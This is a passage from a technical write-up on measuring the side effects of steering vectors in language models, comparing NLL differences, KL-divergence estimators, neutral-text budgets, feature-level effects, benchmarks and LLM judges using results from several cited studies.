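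The unsteered model's own answers are also a weak test for new kinds of bad behaviour, for the same reason that KL(p0||ps) gives little weight to insults that only the steered model writes. If a steered model started to insult users in 5% of its answers and otherwise wrote as before, the perplexity of a 100-token answer from the unsteered model would rise by only 0.05%. Detecting this change would require scoring the steered model's answers under both models.

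### Answers written by other people or models

Researchers can avoid the built-in fall by using questions and answers that the model didn't write. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) measured the damage from steering by the perplexity of 128 high-quality answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and rated. They divided a vector's intended effect by the relative increase in this perplexity to find settings with a large effect and little damage.

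As with other texts by people, the direction of the change is informative, because an increase in perplexity shows that the model has moved away from answers that people rated highly. But von Rütte and colleagues also fitted a curve in which the logarithm of perplexity grows with the square of the steering strength. This curve is lowest at strength 0, so it cannot represent a vector that makes good answers more probable. They based the curve on their results, and it may describe strong steering well. For weak steering towards quality, which was one of their targets, it would be better to use the measured values than the fitted curve.

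Oyama and colleagues scored fixed answers under hundreds of models, using 10,000 question-answer pairs from each of two public instruction-tuning collections, Tulu 3 and Infinity-Instruct. Hao and colleagues lacked training answers, but these are public for models trained on either collection. Anyone who wants to test steering against real reference answers could start with such a model.

Fixed answers can also measure the distance between models about as well as the models' own answers do. Oyama and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between each pair of eight chat models, first from fixed answers and then from answers the models wrote. The two methods ranked the pairs in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94, though the correlation was 0.83 with 24 models and fewer questions. These models were trained separately, so the agreement may not hold for a model and its steered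 version.

Their results for models before and after further training show that the average can move in either direction. The table gives the change in nats per answer. The last two columns concern the link between question and answer, defined as the answer's log-likelihood given its question minus its log-likelihood with the question left blank.

| Starting model | Trained on | Tulu 3 answers | Infinity-Instruct answers | Link, Tulu 3 | Link, Infinity-Instruct |
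|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B | Tulu 3 preferences | −24.0 | −32.1 | +2.4 | −7.2 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Tulu 3 | +108.4 | −34.5 | +34.3 | −3.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tulu 3 | +43.3 | −9.9 | +5.7 | −6.2 |
| Qwen 2 7B | Infinity-Instruct | +5.1 | +5.4 | −1.6 | +0.4 |

Training on Tulu 3 made its answers much more probable under the SmolLM2 and Qwen 2.5 models. The Llama model had already been trained to imitate the Tulu 3 answers, and its further training, which used comparisons between better and worse answers, made them less probable. This isn't surprising, since the Tulu 3 answers were nearly the model's own by then. Reference answers from a model's training data may therefore have a weaker form of the bias that affects its own completions.

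Answers from elsewhere have the opposite problem, because the model may never write anything like them. If they are long, formal and full of headings, a vector that favours headings will raise their likelihood whatever they contain. The link in the last two columns reduces this problem, because a general preference for headings raises the likelihood of the answer both with and without its question, and most of the effect cancels. In all four rows, the link became stronger on the collection used for training and weaker on the other, while the plain log-likelihoods showed no such pattern. Four models is a small sample and a gain of 0.4 nats is tiny, but the same calculation would be easy to try on a steered model. A model that wrote fluently about weddings whatever the user asked would have a weak link, because the question would hardly help it predict the answer.

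Another option is to label the answers in advance. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) uses pairs of desired and undesired answers, as Xu and colleagues do, but plots the two groups separately to show whether a vector promotes the desired answers, suppresses the undesired ones, or does both. The method also rescales each model's likelihoods separately, using the most probable undesired answer and the least probable desired one. As with column centring, this step could hide a loss that affects all the answers equally, so the unscaled values are worth keeping.

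Labels would also improve the own-answer test. The researcher has the unsteered model answer each question several times, grades the answers, and averages the likelihood changes separately for good and bad ones. In the mathematics example, the right answers gained 0.28 nats and the wrong ones lost 0.96, which shows that the vector is an improvement. The harmful vector would give the same overall average, but the right answers would lose about 0.53 nats and the wrong ones would gain 0.58.

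## When the NLL difference estimates KL divergence

In a footnote, Hao and colleagues say that their NLL difference approximates the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered models on their questions. If this is right, a set of saved answers would be enough to measure how far steering has moved the model's whole distribution of answers. Whether it is right depends on how the unsteered model generated the answers and how many there are.

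The NLL difference for an answer is −D, and KL(p0||ps) is the average of −D over everything the unsteered model could write. The average over a sample of answers is a good estimate under four conditions:

1. The unsteered model samples its answers at temperature 1, so that each answer appears as often as its probability implies. (A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier, and one above 1 evens out the probabilities.)
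2. Every token remains available during sampling, however improbable it is.
3. Both models score the complete answer, including the marker that ends it.
4. The sample is large enough for chance differences between answers to average out.

The first three conditions make the estimate unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. The fourth keeps the error of any one measurement small.

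Even then, the heat map colours are not KL divergences, because they show relative changes in per-token perplexity and one of the maps is column-centred.

### Greedy and truncated decoding

Researchers often generate answers greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, because this gives the same answer every time. In the earlier three-answer example, steering changed the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The table gives the average NLL difference for several ways of generating the unsteered answers.

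| Decoding | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average NLL difference, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | +0.168 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | +0.079 |
| Two most probable answers only | 67% | 33% | 0% | +0.263 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | −0.154 |

Only the first row gives KL(p0||ps). Greedy decoding always produces A, which steering made more probable, so the NLL falls even though the two models differ. A temperature of 0.5 halves the estimate because B appears less often. Excluding C raises it by more than half because C's gain no longer offsets part of B's loss. In another example, the errors could be in the opposite direction, so there is no simple correction.

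Hao and colleagues do not specify how the unsteered model generated its answers. When describing their other experiments, they say they never sampled from steered models, to keep their results reproducible. If they treated the unsteered model the same way, it generated its answers by greedy decoding and the footnote is wrong.

Greedy answers would also change the meaning of the heat maps. A model's own answers are guaranteed to lose probability on average only if the model sampled them, so a widespread loss among greedy answers would be an empirical finding. This would be unsurprising, though, because a greedy answer is often already so probable that it has little room to gain.

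Yes/no questions don't require sampling at all. Each model's forward pass gives the probabilities of both answers, so the KL divergence can be calculated exactly. If steering lowers the probability of "No" from 0.95 to 0.5, the divergence is

0.95 · ln(0.95 / 0.5) + 0.05 · ln(0.05 / 0.5) = 0.49

The NLL difference on the greedy answer alone would be 0.64. If steering instead raises the probability of "No" to 0.97, the KL divergence is 0.006 and the NLL difference on the greedy answer is −0.02.

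When generating longer answers, many programs exclude unlikely tokens by default. Oyama and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but allowed only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, then kept only the most probable of these that together make up 95% of the probability. They used the results mainly to rank pairs of models, where a moderate bias may not matter much, but it matters more when estimating the divergence itself. If the excluded tokens have a combined probability of 2% at a typical position, an untruncated sample of 200 tokens would avoid all of them only about 2% of the time, so truncated samples come from a small part of the model's distribution.

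Users receive text from the truncated distributions, so one could compare those instead. But KL(p0||ps) is then infinite if the unsteered model can produce any token that the steered model's cut-off excludes.

A length limit, such as the 768 tokens Oyama and colleagues used, does less harm. If both models score the same opening part of every answer, the average estimates the divergence between their distributions over openings of that length, which is never greater than the full divergence. Discarding unfinished answers is worse because it leaves too high a proportion of short answers in the sample.

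The end marker matters when steering changes the length of answers. Suppose the unsteered model stops after "Paris." with probability 0.9, while the steered model stops there with probability 0.3 and otherwise goes on to describe the city. The end marker adds 1.10 nats to the NLL difference for the short answer, which would be zero without it.

### How many answers the average needs

In the three-answer example, a sampled answer is A or C 70% of the time, and both give a negative estimate of the KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Averages over small samples can also be negative. Amini and colleagues describe this as a problem for reinforcement learning methods that rely on the divergence being at least zero.

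Let s be the standard deviation of D over the unsteered model's answers. The standard error of an average over n independent answers is s/√n. Under weak steering, the divergence itself is about s²/2, for reasons explained below. For the estimate to lie three standard errors above zero, we therefore need

s²/2 = 3s/√n, or n = 36/s²

| Standard deviation of D, nats | KL(p0\|\|ps), nats | Answers needed |
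|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 144 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 900 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 3,600 |

Halving the strength of a weak vector halves s and so quadruples the number of answers needed. Hao and colleagues' free-form test has ten questions for each attribute, written by DeepSeek R1. With one sampled answer to each and s = 0.2, the standard error would be 0.063, about three times the divergence, and the estimate would have a 38% chance of being negative. Long answers usually have a larger s because more tokens can change, so the actual results may be more reliable than this. Reporting the spread of the individual differences would show whether they are.

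If one can afford only a certain number of answers, it is better to ask more questions than to sample several answers to each. Oyama and colleagues show this for a related estimate, using a formula that also applies to the average of D. With N questions and M answers to each, the sampling variance is

B/N + W/(N · M)

where B is the variance between questions and W is the average variance among answers to the same question. For a fixed total N · M, only the first term depends on how the answers are divided up, and it is smallest with one answer per question.

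### Why single texts change more than the average

At low strengths, the log-likelihood of a single text changes in proportion to the strength α. Small changes in a model's activations have roughly proportional effects on its log-probabilities, so

D(x) ≈ α · g(x)

where g(x) is a fixed number for each text. Doubling the strength doubles the change.

The average over unsteered texts cannot behave this way. If the average of g were positive, steering would make the unsteered model's texts more probable on average, which is impossible. A negative average is also impossible, because reversing the vector would make it positive. The average of g must therefore be zero, so the gains and losses proportional to the strength cancel, and what remains of the average of D grows with the square of the strength.

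The size of this remainder follows from the fact that exp D averages exactly 1 over unsteered texts. For small D, exp D is about 1 + D + D²/2, so

average of D ≈ −½ · average of D²

Because the average of D is so much smaller than a typical D, the average of D² is almost the same as the variance of D. This gives

KL(p0||ps) ≈ ½ · Var(D)

The other divergence has nearly the same value. The steered model writes each text exp D times as often as the unsteered model, or about 1 + D times. The average of D over steered texts is therefore about the average of D + D² over unsteered texts, which is again half the average of D².

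The next table extends the three-answer example to lower strengths, assuming that steering changes the log probability ratio between any two answers in proportion to the strength.

| Strength | D for answer B, nats | KL(p0\|\|ps), nats | Half the variance of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.10 | 0.168 | 0.198 |
| 0.1 | −0.095 | 0.00195 | 0.00198 |
| 0.01 | −0.0093 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

Each time the strength falls by a factor of ten, B's loss shrinks by a factor of about ten and the divergence by a factor of about a hundred. At strength 0.1, B still loses 9% of its probability, but the average NLL rises by only 0.002 nats, which could be mistaken for no effect. In general, when the average NLL rises by 0.02 nats, the log-probability of a typical text has changed by about 0.2 nats, ten times as much.

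At low strengths, a ranking of texts is therefore more informative than an average. Measuring the change for a fixed text involves no random sampling, so even a small change is easy to detect. The order of the texts also stays roughly the same as the strength decreases, because all the changes shrink by about the same factor. At very low strengths, rounding errors become as large as the changes, so it is better to run the models with 32-bit numbers.

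### Estimating the divergence from the variance

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* proves the half-variance formula under the assumption that both models are close to the source of the texts. When the unsteered model wrote the texts, it is the source, so only the steered model needs to be close to it. The paper confirms that the formula still works when one of the compared models generated the texts.

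Estimating the divergence from the variance takes far fewer texts than estimating it from the average. With s = 0.2 and 900 answers, the standard error of the average is a third of the divergence. If D is roughly normally distributed, the standard error of half the variance is only about 5% of the divergence. However, half the variance only approximates the divergence, so some error would remain even with more data.

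The researchers tested a single-token version of the formula on Llama 2 7B and its chat version. For each text, they compared an estimate based on the spread of the changes in token log-probabilities with the sum of the exact divergences at every position. The correlation across texts was 0.89. A test of whole-text distances between 287 models gave a correlation of 0.90, but it used a stand-in for the true divergence because the true value is extremely difficult to compute. These high correlations show that the formula ranks cases well, but its values could still be too high or too low. The researchers warn that the token version tends to overestimate the divergence.

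Oyama and colleagues extend the formula to questions and answers. They compare three quantities:

- the average of D² over all answers
- the variance of D over all answers
- the variance of D among answers to the same question, averaged over questions

When the models are close, half of any of these three quantities approximates the average KL divergence. The first exceeds the second by the square of the overall average of D, and the second exceeds the third by the variance of the per-question averages of D. Both relations are exact, but the gaps become negligible when steering is weak.

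They can be large when a vector strongly affects only a few questions. Suppose steering leaves nine questions in ten unchanged, and on the tenth D is normally distributed with mean −2 and variance 4. The true divergence is 2 nats on that question and 0.2 on average. The three quantities are 0.80, 0.76 and 0.40. Halving them gives estimates of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.20, of which only the third is right. That estimate requires at least two answers per question, which is a reason to depart from the rule of one answer each. A large gap between the estimates also suggests that steering is too strong or too uneven for the first two to be accurate.

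The researchers compared sampled divergences with variance estimates from a shared pool of answers written by all the models. With 24 models, the rank correlation was 0.91 for pairs from the same family, such as two versions of Llama, and 0.78 for pairs from different families. This fits the assumption that the models must be close, and a weakly steered model should be closer to its original than most members of a family are to one another. These correlations use the average of the sampled divergence in the two directions. When the researchers kept the directions separate, the correlation over all pairs fell from 0.83 to 0.71, because the variance is the same in both directions.

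Two models can be similar and still differ by many nats on a long text. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* used the variance formula to compare many kinds of change to a model. Late in training, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differed by 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte. The median difference was 0.40 bits per byte for fine-tuning and 0.44 for storing the weights in 8 bits. Even 0.01 bits per byte adds up to about 7 nats over 1,000 bytes, so the difference over a whole text is not small in the sense the derivation requires. The estimates were stable across random samples from the Pile, but the study did not test other kinds of text.

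The formula may still work for long texts. If D is normally distributed with mean μ and variance s², the average of exp D is exp(μ + s²/2). Since this average must be 1, μ is exactly −s²/2, however large s is. The change over a long text is a sum of many small changes, so a roughly normal distribution is plausible. But the average of exp D depends heavily on the few texts with the largest D, and a normal distribution is least likely to fit there.

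A similar rule applies to single predictions when the vector is added just before the model converts its activations into raw scores for the tokens. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the divergence at that position is about half the variance of the changes in raw score, weighted by the tokens' unsteered probabilities. A vector that raised every score by the same amount would have no effect, whatever its length. The paper's method searches for vectors that improve a response's score under a reward model, and uses this formula to favor vectors that change the output less.

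In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the divergence depended on both the length and the direction of the vectors. Penalising length directly gave a total length of 48 and a divergence of 0.92 nats per response, while the variance penalty gave a length of 340 and a divergence of 47.5. The length was about 7 times as great and the divergence about 52 times, close to the factor of 49 expected if divergence grows with the square of length. Without any penalty, the length was 1.4 times that under the variance penalty. Length alone would account for a doubling of the divergence, but it was 3.4 times as large, so the variance penalty had evidently led to directions that disturb the output less.

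### Answers that only the steered model gives

Suppose the unsteered model gives a dangerous answer once in a million times, and steering raises this to 1% while reducing all other answers in proportion. Each of the others then has a likelihood change of −0.01005. The two divergences are

KL(p0||ps) ≈ 0.010

KL(ps||p0) = 0.01 · ln(10,000) + 0.99 · (−0.01005) ≈ 0.082

As in the earlier example of a steered model that insults users, KL(p0||ps) gives the new answer almost no weight.

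A sample of 1,000 unsteered answers has only a 0.1% chance of including the dangerous one. Without it, every answer in the sample loses 0.010 nats of log-probability. The average is then an almost perfect estimate of KL(p0||ps), with no visible noise. But a harmless change of wording could easily produce the same average, so it doesn't show that anything important has happened.

Finding such answers also requires sampling from the steered model. The researcher samples its answers at temperature 1, scores each one under both models, and averages D to estimate KL(ps||p0). Ranking the answers by D and reading those at the top also helps. In the example, 1,000 steered answers would contain about ten dangerous ones, each with a likelihood change of +9.2 nats. Even 300 would contain at least one about 95% of the time. However, every new vector requires new steered answers, whereas the unsteered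 answers can be reused.

Scoring unsteered answers along with steered ones detects text that steering removes as well as text it adds. If steering nearly eliminates a warning that the original model gave 1% of the time, the steered answers will almost never contain it. About 1% of the unsteered answers will, and the NLL of those answers will rise sharply under steering.

It is tempting to avoid the new answers by giving each saved answer a weight of exp D. Weighted in this way, the unsteered answers stand in for steered ones, and with enough of them any average would come out right. This technique is called importance sampling. In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (2018), the mathematicians Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis showed that the number of samples it needs is roughly

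exp(KL(ps||p0))

provided that D for steered answers usually lies close to its average. A divergence of 10 nats per answer would require about 22,000 saved answers, and 20 nats would require nearly 500 million. For long answers, generating new text is usually much cheaper.

The condition about D matters too. In the dangerous-answer example, it would take about a million saved answers to see the dangerous answer once, but the formula suggests that one or two are enough, since exp(0.082) is about 1.1. The formula fails because D for that answer is far from its average. A small divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a small sample contains every answer that matters.

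### Estimators with less noise

The plain NLL difference uses only the probability of the token that the model happened to choose at each position. Amini and colleagues use the probabilities of all the tokens instead. They sample an answer as usual, but at each position they calculate the exact divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, and then add up these divergences:

KL(p0||ps) = average over unsteered answers of Σ KL(p0(· | q, y<t) || ps(· | q, y<t))

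Here q is the question, y<t is the part of the answer before position t, and the dot stands for every token that could come next, including the end marker. Suppose that at one position the unsteered model gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the steered model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The plain estimate adds 0.118 if the sampled token is "yes" and −0.693 if it is "no". The new estimate adds the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.118 + 0.1 × (−0.693) ≈ 0.037, whichever token is sampled.

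The estimate is still unbiased, and it is never negative because each term is a divergence. Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is never greater than that of the plain estimate. The remaining noise comes from sampling the earlier tokens, so one-token answers have none. The estimate requires little extra computation because the models already compute all these probabilities.

The researchers tested the method on a GPT-2 model of film reviews and a version they had fine-tuned to write positive ones. They took 512 short openings from existing reviews and sampled 4,000 continuations of each from the fine-tuned model. Both estimates averaged 6.76. With one continuation per opening, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the plain estimate and 0.11 for the new estimate. The variance therefore fell by about half, roughly the same reduction as doubling the sample would give. Because the continuations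 came from the fine-tuned model, the divergence measured here corresponds to KL(ps||p0) for steering. Estimating KL(ps||p0) requires sampling steered answers and swapping the two models in the formula.

John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher, proposed another estimate that is never negative. For texts from the unsteered model, it averages

−D(x) + exp D(x) − 1

The added term, exp D − 1, averages zero, so the estimate remains unbiased. In the three-answer example, the values for A, B and C are 0.013, 0.432 and 0.307, and their weighted average is again 0.168. The standard deviation for one answer falls from 0.63 to 0.19. When D is small, each value is close to D²/2, so under weak steering the estimate has the same advantage as the half-variance formula without its bias.

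The estimate with the added part can go badly wrong when steering makes a text much less probable. In the film-review test, Amini and colleagues found that its average was 6.28 instead of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 2.54 for one continuation per opening. The problem came from rare negative reviews, which the new model almost never wrote but the original model gave a high probability, so the ratio between the two probabilities was enormous. They attribute the bias to numerical instability in computing this ratio. When they multiplied the added part by the number that minimises the variance, the estimate was no noisier than the plain one, but no better either.

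The dangerous answer causes the same problem, as a sample of 1,000 unsteered answers without it shows.

| Quantity | Value, nats |
|---|---|
| True KL(p0\|\|ps) | 0.010 |
| True KL(ps\|\|p0) | 0.082 |
| Average NLL difference | 0.010 |
| Schulman's estimate | 0.00005 |
| Half the variance of D | 0 |

Schulman's estimate is 200 times too small in this sample. It is correct on average only because one sampled answer in a million is the dangerous one, which contributes nearly 10,000. All 1,000 answers in this sample changed by the same amount, so the half-variance formula gives zero and neither estimate shows any sign of error. It is therefore worth computing the plain average as well and checking whether it disagrees with them.

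The probabilities of all the tokens can sometimes reveal a rare answer that no sample contains. If the dangerous answer starts with an unusual word, the steered model will give that word a probability of about 1% at the first position, and a list of the tokens that gained most will include it. If the answer starts with a common word such as "I", the two models' probabilities may not differ until several words later, after an opening that the unsteered model almost never produces.

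Entesari and colleagues face this limitation in their measurements. They calculate the divergence of the steered predictions from the unsteered ones over all possible next tokens at each position in text that the unsteered model wrote. They warn that the total is not KL(ps||p0), which requires the same calculation on text from the steered model. The two can differ greatly if steering makes the model write openings it would otherwise avoid, because the measurement excludes the predictions that follow those openings.

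## Likelihood changes compared with other measures of side effects

When sampling at temperature 1, a steered model writes text x exactly exp D(x) times as often as the unsteered model, where D(x) is the likelihood change. This prediction hardly matters for a long answer. An answer of 50 tokens might have a log-likelihood of −40, so the unsteered model writes it about four times in a billion billion attempts. A likelihood change of +3 makes it 20 times as frequent, which is still too rare to observe in practice.

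Users care about kinds of answers, such as rude or wrong ones. Drawing conclusions about these kinds from a likelihood change requires assuming that the scored text is representative of many similar texts. Researchers have tried several measures that rely less on this assumption, but each has its own gaps.

### KL divergence on neutral text

Stronger steering usually increases the intended effect and the side effects together, so a comparison of two vectors can simply favour the one that the researcher applied more strongly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoid this by comparing directions at an equal side effect, which they define as

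K = average over neutral sentences x of KL(p0(· | x) || ps(· | x))

They use 200 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compute the divergence K only for the token after each sentence. They test each direction at six strengths and estimate its intended effect at the strength where K reaches a fixed value. Since K grows roughly with the square of the strength, they interpolate in √K between the two nearest measurements.

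The budget is the K that an ordinary mean-difference vector produces when it is a tenth as long as the activation, or a hundredth as long in Gemma. For truthfulness and sentiment, the budget was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

The direction that best detects a concept can be worse for steering than the mean difference. For truthfulness, at the same K, the best detecting direction moved the margin between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did. It is not closely aligned with the mean difference (cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46), and the budget allowed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much strength, which was too little to compensate. For sentiment, the best detecting direction steered about as well as the mean difference.

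A budget also improves the random control. Vectors of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts, so matching the random vector to the real one by K ensures that both disturb neutral text equally. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards saying "I don't know" on PopQA, a set of factual questions. On questions to which a model had given varying wrong answers, the vector raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Random directions with the same K raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect came from the vector's direction.

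However, K controls the disturbance only on the neutral sentences. At 0.002 nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any property of the next token changes by at most about 3 points on average. The budget for the "I don't know" vector followed the same rule, yet the vector changed behaviour on some questions by 44 points. That change was intended, but an unwanted one could be just as large. The vector also made the models decline 7%, 3% and 1% more of the questions they had answered correctly.

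Sadeghi and Becker warn that equal K "need not imply equal disruption of task-specific behavior". One possible reason is that the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context, as it does in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. A strength that is mild after a Wikipedia sentence may then be excessive after a question. It would be easy to compute K on task prompts as well and report both values.

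### Changes in other internal features

Side effects can also appear inside the model before they show in its output. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied 300 sparse autoencoder features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction at the last token of Wikipedia passages 48 tokens long, and recorded the changes in the raw scores for the next token and in a fixed panel of features at a later layer. The main measures are:

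- **Stability:** how closely the change in raw scores in each passage matches the average change over all passages. It is the average absolute cosine similarity, so 1 means that the changes always lie along the same line.
- **Collateral count:** the number of later features whose activation changes by more than 0.05. Duan usually divides this by the size of the change in raw scores.
- **KL shift:** the average KL(p0||ps) for the next token.

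The KL shift was tiny in tests on new passages, rounding to 0.000 nats in GPT-2 small, 0.001 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.006 or 0.007 in Pythia 70M. Yet steering changed an average of 12 to 15 later features by more than the threshold in GPT-2 small, and 23 to 27 in Pythia. These changes are not side effects in the sense used here unless they reach the output. But the KL shift covers only one token, and the altered features could still affect later tokens. The number of changed features also depends on the threshold and on which features are in the panel, so it works better as an early warning than as a measure of harm.

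Duan then tried to predict these effects without steering. The predictors included how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours, how often the feature is active together with other features, and how strongly its direction points towards particular output tokens. The rank correlation between predicted and measured collateral counts was 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B.

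In GPT-2 small, features predicted to steer cleanly did better on new passages than features predicted to steer poorly. Their stability was higher (0.61 against 0.54), and their collateral count per unit of effect was lower (3.5 against 4.0). In Pythia only stability was clearly better, and in Llama only the collateral count was (0.21 against 0.28). In Gemma the collateral count was slightly better (0.433 against 0.450). The most useful predictor also differed between models. Someone with thousands of candidate features could use such predictions to decide which to try first, but would have to refit them for each model.

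### Benchmark scores

A benchmark directly tests whether a steered model can still do a task. The table gives Hao and colleagues' MMLU results at strength 2 for each number of example pairs used to make the vector, as average percentages relative to the unsteered model.

| Example pairs | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7 | −60.0 |
| 2 | −8.9 | −31.6 |
| 3 | −4.8 | −17.3 |
| 5 | +3.2 | −9.0 |
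| 8 | +3.3 | −12.4 |
| 13 | +3.6 | −9.3 |
| 21 | +2.1 | −13.8 |
| 34 | +3.4 | −8.4 |
| 55 | +3.2 | −7.4 |
| 89 | +3.7 | −8.4 |

These figures must be changes in the score, with a minus sign for a loss. Hao and colleagues write that vectors from 89 pairs did best in the smaller model and vectors from 55 pairs did best in the larger, and those vectors have the highest figures in their columns. The original caption calls the figures "degradation", which would normally make a negative number an improvement.

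Read this way, the 70B model loses more than the 8B model in every row. Hao and colleagues nevertheless conclude from coherence scores that larger models are more resistant to degradation, while the MMLU results suggest the opposite. A strength of 2 should, if anything, have been mild for the larger model, which kept giving more of the desired answers up to a strength of about 6. But the two models' activations and vectors may differ in length, so it would be better to compare the models at equal K, or at an equal intended effect, than at equal strength.

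The large losses on MMLU from one or two pairs may not reflect lost knowledge. A vector from a single pair contains the difference between "(A)" and "(B)", so it could favour one letter on every MMLU question. Over many pairs, this difference would cancel out if each letter is the desired answer about equally often. Counting how often the steered model picks each letter would show whether the vector favours one.

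### Answers graded by a language model

To measure damage in free-form text, Hao and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate the steered models' answers to their 540 realistic questions, with separate scores for the target behaviour and coherence (grammar and sense). As steering got stronger, coherence fell much faster in the 8B model than in the 70B model.

This can be consistent with the MMLU results, because a model can write fluently and be wrong. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the judge could replace a human rater on these tasks. The judge was also the unsteered version of the larger model, and it might rate text in its own style as more coherent.

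Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, tested whether two judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agree. They steered two Gemma 2 models towards nine concepts, such as London, anger and weddings, and had them continue the words "I think" for 30 tokens. Both judges scored each text for the concept and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied each judge's two scores. They compared the judges on 72 combinations of concept, model and steering method.

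| Measure of agreement | Value |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the judges' scores | 0.84 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.78 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, raw scores | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, after putting both judges on the same scale | 0.85 |

Krippendorff's alpha is low because it counts the constant gap between the judges' scores as disagreement. Gemini's average score was 0.40 and GPT-4o mini's was 0.22. The reported intraclass correlation matches the version of the formula that ignores such gaps. The judges therefore largely agreed on which texts were better but not on how good they were. A rule such as "a score above 0.3 counts as success" would pass the average text with Gemini and fail it with GPT-4o mini, and scores from studies with different judges are not comparable.

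Agreement between the judges also doesn't show that their ratings are correct, because the study had no human ratings and two language models may share the same biases. Thirty tokens are too few to show whether an answer that starts well later goes off topic.

Jafari and colleagues also tried to predict the scores from signals inside the steered model. They used the steering strength, the entropy of the next-token predictions, and the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those the steering vector alone would produce. On held-out runs, these signals explained 47% of the variance in GPT-4o mini's scores and 54% in Gemini's. Steering strength alone may account for some of this, since very strong steering ruins most texts.

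Entropy was ambiguous by itself. In two runs that steered Gemma 2 9B towards Christianity, entropy changed in nearly the same way, but one run scored 0.22 and the other 0.11. The largest attention probability just after the steered layer was a more direct sign of damage, and its correlation with the coherence scores was 0.71 or 0.72, depending on the judge. Signals like these could help readers decide which texts to read first, but about half of the variation in the scores remains unexplained.

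### Likelihoods of chosen answer pairs

Scoring prepared answers avoids the need for a judge. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* was an early proposal to do this, in response to tests that relied on multiple-choice questions. The researchers had steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, which here means accepting changes to its programming, and asked whether it would authorise a more formal tone. The model authorised the change when the prompt included options (A) and (B). With the same steering but without those options, it refused. These are single samples, but they show that success in one format may not carry over to another.

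The researchers therefore took 50 open-ended prompts for each behaviour and had GPT-4 write a desired and an undesired answer to each. They measured the average change in rescaled log-likelihood for each group of answers. The table covers the quarter of each group where the unsteered model's preference for the desired behaviour was weakest.

| Steering | Change in desired answers | Change in undesired answers |
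|---|---|---|
| Towards truth, by adjusting selected attention heads | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Away from hallucination | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Towards corrigibility | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Towards short-term thinking | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In the last two rows, both kinds of answer became less probable, which the difference between their probabilities alone would not have shown. The researchers concluded that some methods work less well than earlier studies had reported.

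Xu and colleagues call the two numbers that they compute from such pairs preference and utility. For a desired answer with probability a and an undesired one with probability b,

preference = ln(a / b)

utility = ln[(a + b) / (1 − a − b)]

Suppose a question calls for "Yes" or "No", and "Yes" is the desired answer.

| | Yes | No | Anything else | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.69 | +2.20 |
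| Steered | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | +1.10 | +0.41 |

Steering has reversed the preference, but the model now gives neither valid answer 40% of the time. The likelihood change of "Yes" alone, +0.41, would have looked like a success without this side effect.

To interpret utility as general usefulness, Xu and colleagues assume that the probability of each answer is the probability of a valid answer multiplied by the model's preference for that side. This makes sense when the two answers are the only valid ones, but not for long texts. If two restaurant reviews of 50 tokens each have an NLL of 50, their combined probability is about 4 × 10⁻²², even if the model writes a good review every time.

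Some evidence suggests that training on such likelihoods improves what a model writes. Xu and colleagues trained steering vectors to increase preference while keeping both answers probable, and a language model graded the steered text for the concept, instruction following and fluency. On a scale from 0 to 2, these vectors scored 1.65 in both Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, while mean-difference vectors scored 1.06 and 1.00. The best other training method scored 1.56 and 1.64, so the advantage over it was negligible in Qwen. The other training methods also learn from the likelihoods of fixed answers, so the results support training on likelihoods in general more than separating preference from the probability of both answers.

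### Why the measures can disagree

Scoring a fixed text can't show how early errors compound, because the model is always given the correct earlier tokens. Suppose a steered model has a 2% chance of switching to the wrong language at every token, and its predictions are otherwise unchanged. On a correct answer of 200 tokens, each token's probability falls by 2%, so the likelihood change is −4.0 nats and perplexity rises by only 2%. But when the model writes 200 tokens itself, it switches at least once in 98% of its answers. The foreign word then becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a whole paragraph in the wrong language may follow. K on neutral sentences can't show this either.

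A small likelihood change can also flip the model's top choice:

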